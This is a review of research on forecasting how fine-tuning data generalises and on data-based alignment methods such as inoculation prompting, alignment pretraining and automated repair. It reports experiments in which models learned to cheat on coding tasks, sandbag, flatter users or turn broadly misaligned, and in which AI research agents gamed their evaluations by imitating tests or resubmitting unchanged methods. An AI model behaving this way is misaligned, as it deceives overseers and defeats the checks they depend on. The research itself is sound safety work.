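Developers often train a model with a fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a shared default persona influences the model's answers under every system prompt. A behaviour trained close to this persona should therefore spread to all system prompts, while training under a very different persona should have a more local effect.

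They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under 15 system prompts to show each of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tasks. The goblins refer to a case that OpenAI reported, in which a chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona began to use them elsewhere. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured the narrowness of the behaviour:

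$$\Delta = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 15% under the others has a narrowness of 45 points.

Before fine-tuning, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt and averaged its activations. The distance between this average and the average under the model's default set-up indicates how far the prompt moves the model from its default persona. Greater distance correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

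A developer could use this measurement before training, but Zhao and colleagues report correlations across the models they trained, not forecasts for new behaviours. They also warn that distance predicts which prompts will give narrower spread than others, but not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

Their interventions are a stronger test. They first trained Qwen under a "playful mentor" prompt to give the same answers to web text as it did by default. If the theory is right, the effects of later training under that prompt should spread more widely.

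| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Imitate default answers | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

All three behaviours spread more widely, as predicted. But the distance fell by 94% while the narrowness of the goblin behaviour fell by only 17%, so something besides distance kept that behaviour narrow.

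Zhao and colleagues also tested penalising a model for changing its default answers while it was trained under another prompt. With ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty mostly confined the trained behaviour to the training prompt, as expected. With reinforcement learning on coding problems, it reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt. The theory had predicted only that the penalty would stop cheating from spreading, not that it would stop the model from learning to cheat. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Because they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, it still needs a separate test.

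The model also does not predict which behaviour a dataset will teach. Zhao and colleagues chose the four behaviours and built the data to produce them.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact meaning to the idea that some solutions are simpler than others. Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. The theory describes how Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights and favours those that explain the data, chooses between groups of settings. After $n$ examples, it favours the group with the lowest value of

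$$F_n \approx nL + c\ln n$$

Here $L$ is the group's lowest average loss and $c$ is its learning coefficient. A low $c$ means a relatively large range of weights gives almost the same loss.

Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, A scores about 5,092 and B about 5,361, so learning favours A, which has the lower score. With 100,000 examples, A scores about 50,115 and B about 49,576, so learning favours B despite its greater complexity. The preference changes at about 43,000 examples. If both solutions had the same loss, as the counting and nesting rules can, learning would favour A at any dataset size.

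On this theory, the data shapes a model's internal structure by changing the loss and the learning coefficient of each possible solution. Adding strings that only the nesting rule labels correctly would raise the counting rule's loss. Less obvious changes to the data might make one solution less precise than another without changing the correct labels.

The formula describes an idealised learner. Fine-tuning starts from particular weights and takes a limited number of steps, so it may never reach the solution Bayesian learning would favour. Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient by making small changes to the weights of a model they have already trained. They can use the estimate to study how a model's structure develops, but a forecaster would first need to find the solutions a future run might reach.

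### What a predictive theory would need as input

Besides the text of the examples, a theory that predicted behaviour from a new dataset would need the system prompt and the format, since both affect how far behaviour spreads. It would need the training recipe, since a kernel approximation may hold for a short run but fail for a longer one. It would also need the test questions or a description of the situations in which people will use the model.

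The hardest input to supply is information about what the model learned in pretraining. Kernel theory represents this information as similarities between inputs. The ease-of-learning account requires the relative strength of the model's features, and persona selection requires the characters that the model can imitate and how likely each is. Singular learning theory requires the learning coefficients of the solutions that training could reach.

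For an open model, the weights contain all of this information, but not in a form that anyone can read. A developer can calculate gradient similarities between 10,000 training examples and 200 test questions, but these two million comparisons describe the model only at the start of training and only for those questions. No similar procedure lists every character the model could adopt or every feature a dataset might strengthen.

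Knowing the pretraining data does not replace examining the model. Companies usually keep the data secret, and even with a complete copy it would be hard to make a prediction. OLMo 3's data is public, but checkpoints only 20 billion tokens apart gave opposite results on one small test of generalisation. A description such as "trained on two trillion tokens of this mixture" would not distinguish those checkpoints.

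A forecaster with the full weights, data and training recipe could find out how the model generalises by training it, but the aim is to predict this without training. A useful theory has to replace the weights with a much shorter description that still distinguishes models that will generalise differently. Distance from the default persona is one such description, and it helps predict how far a behaviour will spread between system prompts. Nobody has yet found a description that also predicts which behaviour an unfamiliar dataset will teach.

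## Using forecasts to choose training data for alignment

A developer with a forecast must still decide what to do with the candidate dataset. Data-based alignment, which means trying to make a model behave as intended mainly by choosing its training data, consists largely of such decisions. These decisions depend on how often the forecaster is wrong and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

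### What a 70% accurate forecast is worth

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate datasets and wants to know which would make the target model more deceptive. Suppose also that 22% of them would, the overall share of increases in the AlignmentForecastBench test set, and that the forecaster correctly classifies 70% of the harmful datasets and 70% of the harmless ones. The 70% is based on the decomposed forecaster's balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which is an average of two rates that may differ.

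| | Would increase deception | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 154 | 234 | 388 |
| Cleared | 66 | 546 | 612 |

About 40% of the flagged datasets would be harmful (154 of 388), as would about 11% of the cleared ones (66 of 612). Most of the warnings would be false alarms because harmless datasets outnumber harmful ones by more than three to one. The benchmark includes flawed datasets on purpose, so harmful datasets may be rarer in ordinary use. If only 5% of a developer's ordinary datasets were harmful, about 11% of the datasets the same forecaster flagged would be harmful, as would about 2% of those it cleared.

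These figures apply to one failure mode at a time. If the benchmark's 16 failure modes were independent, a dataset cleared on all of them would still have an 84% chance of increasing at least one. Failure modes tend to increase together, so the real chance is probably much lower, but the developer still can't treat 11% as the chance that anything will go wrong.

Whether the forecast is worth having depends on costs. Let $H$ be the cost of training on a harmful dataset, and let $E$ be the cost of a precaution that always prevents the harm, such as very careful editing. Without a forecast, the developer can train on everything, at an average cost of $0.22H$ per dataset, or take the precaution every time, at a cost of $E$. Taking it only for flagged datasets costs $0.388E + 0.066H$. If $H$ is 100, the options compare as follows:

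| Cost of the precaution | Never take it | Always take it | Take it when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | **5** | 8.5 |
| 20 | 22 | 20 | **14.4** |
| 50 | **22** | 50 | 26.0 |

The forecast saves money only when the precaution costs between about 11% and 40% as much as the harm would. These percentages are the chances of harm for cleared and flagged datasets, respectively. If the precaution costs less than about 11%, the developer should take it even for cleared datasets. A forecaster of this quality could therefore help sort routine data, but it couldn't justify skipping precautions where a failure would be catastrophic.

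### What to do with a flagged dataset

The developer can train on a flagged dataset anyway and test the model for the predicted failure before anyone uses it. They can also edit the data or change the training recipe, for example by training only the later layers.

Another option is a staged test, in which the developer trains a proxy model first. The proxy in the earlier example shows a side effect for 70% of harmful datasets and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. If a flagged dataset starts with a 40% chance of harm, and the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's, a bad result from the proxy raises that chance to about 90% and a clean result lowers it to about 17%. Even after a clean result, the dataset would be riskier than one the forecaster had cleared.

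Refusing a flagged dataset avoids the predicted side effect, but the model also misses whatever else it would have learned from the data. A developer who refuses every flagged dataset also never finds out which warnings were false, and so can't measure the forecaster's accuracy or improve it. To find out, the developer could train isolated copies of the model on a few of the refused datasets.

### Filtering data with forecasts

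Chen and colleagues tested whether forecasts could guide edits to a training dataset. A language model summarises the dataset and forecasts how likely each failure mode is to increase. If any forecast is higher than the level for harmless data, a classifier reads the rows alongside the forecast and its reasoning, and deletes the rows that show the predicted behaviour. The process repeats until no forecast exceeds that level.

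The first test used 1,000 rows that were already labelled. Half were harmless, a quarter flattered business users, and a quarter gave deliberately weak coding help (sandbagging). Without the forecaster's information, the classifier found 2% of the sandbagging rows, or 9% when its instructions were worded more neutrally. With the information, it found 21%.

They then filtered 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public collection of assistant conversations. All the rows had already passed OpenAI's content filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-guided filter removed 244 of them. For comparison, they also removed 244 rows at random. The table shows the average rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers after training, in percentage points.

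| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-guided | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-guided filtering worked better than leaving the data alone for all three models, but random deletion worked even better for GPT-4.1. A second round of forecasts and filtering gave the same ranking, and Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for it. Filtering improved only Qwen3.5-4B by clearly more than half a percentage point, and they consider changes of about that size too small to matter in practice.

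Ordinary UltraChat may contain little for filtering to remove. When the researchers made flattering business advice 10% of the data, forecast-guided filtering reduced the rise in misalignment by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

The benefit was unclear in longer conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model talks to the target model in simulated situations and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Across 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two scores is too small to distinguish from chance. In a less complete set of conversations of up to ten turns, the model trained on filtered data did no better than the one trained on unfiltered data.

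Part of the problem may be that the forecaster estimates how hazardous a whole dataset is, while filtering requires judging single rows. It also predicts multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. On this evidence, forecast-guided filtering is worth trying on data that probably contains a substantial flaw, but there is little reason to expect much benefit on data that is already fairly clean.

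### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also keep flawed data and try to change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues, introduced the technique in October 2025 in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

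Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the word's loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.1.

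The same group used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

They also tested the explanation that inoculation works through what the model already expects. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, as expected under this explanation. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on capitals, which the explanation does not account for.

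Wichers and colleagues similarly predicted that the instructions that most strongly bring out a behaviour before training would inoculate against it best. Across the instructions they tried, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated was 0.57 for cheating on coding tasks with Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews. The method failed for the base version of Qwen 2 because no instruction made it cheat before training.

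A developer could use this measurement to discard weak instructions but would still need training runs to choose among the rest. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", a difference few people would have predicted.

The measurement also did not reveal a more serious side effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it under other instructions. The trained model gave misaligned answers even when told to be a direct, honest assistant, while GPT-4.1 without this training did not.

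In another experiment, the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training it on the harmless facts about Hitler. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Inoculated models almost never did so unless the instruction was present at test time, when they nearly always did. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. These results exclude one of the ten inoculated models, which failed to suppress the persona at all.

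Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its own models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues thought this might avoid the problem, and tested it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the false answers, 21.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned under the inoculation instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written them, 11.6% were misaligned under that instruction, and the misalignment disappeared under instructions that were merely similar. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect correctly but overestimated its size.

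### Training on accounts of good behaviour

Alignment pretraining changes the text a model is trained on before it is made into an assistant. The idea is that if most of the training text about AI describes dangerous systems, the model may predict that an AI assistant will be dangerous, and then behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in both directions with four 6.9-billion-parameter models.

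Researchers generated millions of stories, articles and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with one set showing the AI behaving well and another showing it behaving badly. Each set made up about 1% of one model's pretraining text. To test the models, the researchers described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. Some questions had thousands of matching documents, while others came from textbooks that had none.

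| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matching documents | Bad choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results mostly supported the hypothesis. The last column, which covers questions without matching documents, is better evidence of generalisation. In that column, the documents about good behaviour had a large effect and those about bad behaviour had none. These questions still had the same format and similar themes, so they don't test how the models would act in a long conversation or when using tools.

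The hypothesis poorly predicted how the models would behave after further training. All four went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The model that had read about well-behaved AI kept its advantage, making bad choices 9% of the time compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a developer who compared those two straight after pretraining would have chosen the wrong one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen it often.

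Each of these runs took about 20,000 GPU hours. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try several sets of documents on an existing model. Average scores on standard capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

Other groups have trained models on synthetic documents that describe a set of principles or show an AI following them. Reviewing this work, Liu and colleagues report that these documents helped later alignment training to generalise. They also cite one study in which training on positive traits made models better behaved in general, and another in which training on beneficial values made them more sycophantic. Someone who expected good behaviour to spread would have predicted only the first result. Liu and colleagues' own value vectors give more specific forecasts, though weak ones.

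Owain Evans told Qureshi that he expects the effects of narrow training in ethical behaviour to generalise broadly, much as those of narrow training in bad behaviour do. He doubts that this will be enough, because developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour and need it to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a model each month and one in a thousand encounters seriously misaligned behaviour, a million people are affected.

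### The argument that data-based alignment needs a predictive theory

Evans also thinks that researchers lack a rigorous scientific understanding of how to produce reliably aligned models. Together with the results above, this points to an argument that data-based alignment will remain an open problem until somebody can predict generalisation:

1. Training data does not determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.
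2. Tests cover only the behaviours and situations that someone has thought of.
3. A result for one model and training method may not hold for a larger model or for reinforcement learning.
4. A developer who chooses data by training and testing therefore can't know how the model will behave in untested situations without a theory that predicts it.

No finite dataset determines how a model will behave on every input. This would matter little if pretraining reliably led models to the rule that people intended. It seems to have done so in most of the control experiments, but nobody can yet list the exceptions in advance.

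There is good evidence that tests miss important situations. In the experiment with poisoned seafood recipes, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were harmful. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

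They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to put its answer in a code template. Even 5% insecure code had some effect. OpenAI's finding that at least 75% of the data had to be insecure code for misalignment to appear may therefore hold only for questions that look nothing like the training data.

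*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a further reason to doubt tests. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Developers must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People's judgement on such questions may be systematically wrong.

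The evidence about larger models and other training methods is more mixed. Chen and colleagues' forecasts and Tan and colleagues' inoculation experiments involve only supervised fine-tuning. The reversal Tice and colleagues found shows that later training can overturn an earlier ranking. But Anthropic found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its reinforcement learning, so at least one method seems to transfer.

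The argument is most convincing where nobody can check the model's answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research. Developers could train the agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good performance carries over to tasks that people can't. Developers would have to predict this generalisation because they could not measure it. The main alternative, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is to improve human supervision, for example by dividing a hard task into parts that are easier to check, but they think existing methods may not work.

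However, the conclusion is too demanding for a customer-service assistant. Its developer may be satisfied with a measured error rate and a way to fix mistakes, even without a theory of why they occur.

### Whether training, auditing and repairing is enough

Developers have less need to predict failures if they can find and fix them with little effort after training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The study comes mainly from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and its first author also led the work on AlignmentForecastBench.

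AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and data, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety tests. It could then try again. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

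Each test score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 90% on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This discourages agents from raising one score while ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

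For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had not known about. Models trained with the methods the researchers selected for further checks did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, though these 28 could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

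In an early trial closer to commercial practice, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that automated repair of well-understood failures may soon be practical, but they do not claim that it would produce a generally aligned model.

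Chen and colleagues raise the main objection in their paper on forecasting, which is that repeated repair can fit a model to the tests. The evidence from the automated researchers is mixed. Their methods worked on new tests when they had optimised several tests at once, but optimising a single test did not produce a general improvement. The monitor also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Some agents had built training data to imitate a test, and others had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

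Dubiński and colleagues tested repair more directly by training a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it had to use the code template. This repair was far more effective than mixing good data with the bad had been, but 0.41% could still be too high for a model with many users.

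Passing several tests is also weaker evidence than it looks if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. It would pass all three 0.1% of the time if the tests were independent, but could do so almost 10% of the time if they shared a blind spot, such as never asking for an answer in code. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the main ways a safety assessment can be badly wrong even when every individual result is correct. They expect the problem to grow when AI agents do the research, because agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

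Forecasting could help with these blind spots even if it can't predict rates accurately. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing trips and code templates because they knew what was in the training data. A developer could list the unusual topics, formats and instructions in a candidate dataset before training, then add test questions that use each of them. The developer only has to guess where bad behaviour might appear, and the audit can measure how often it does.
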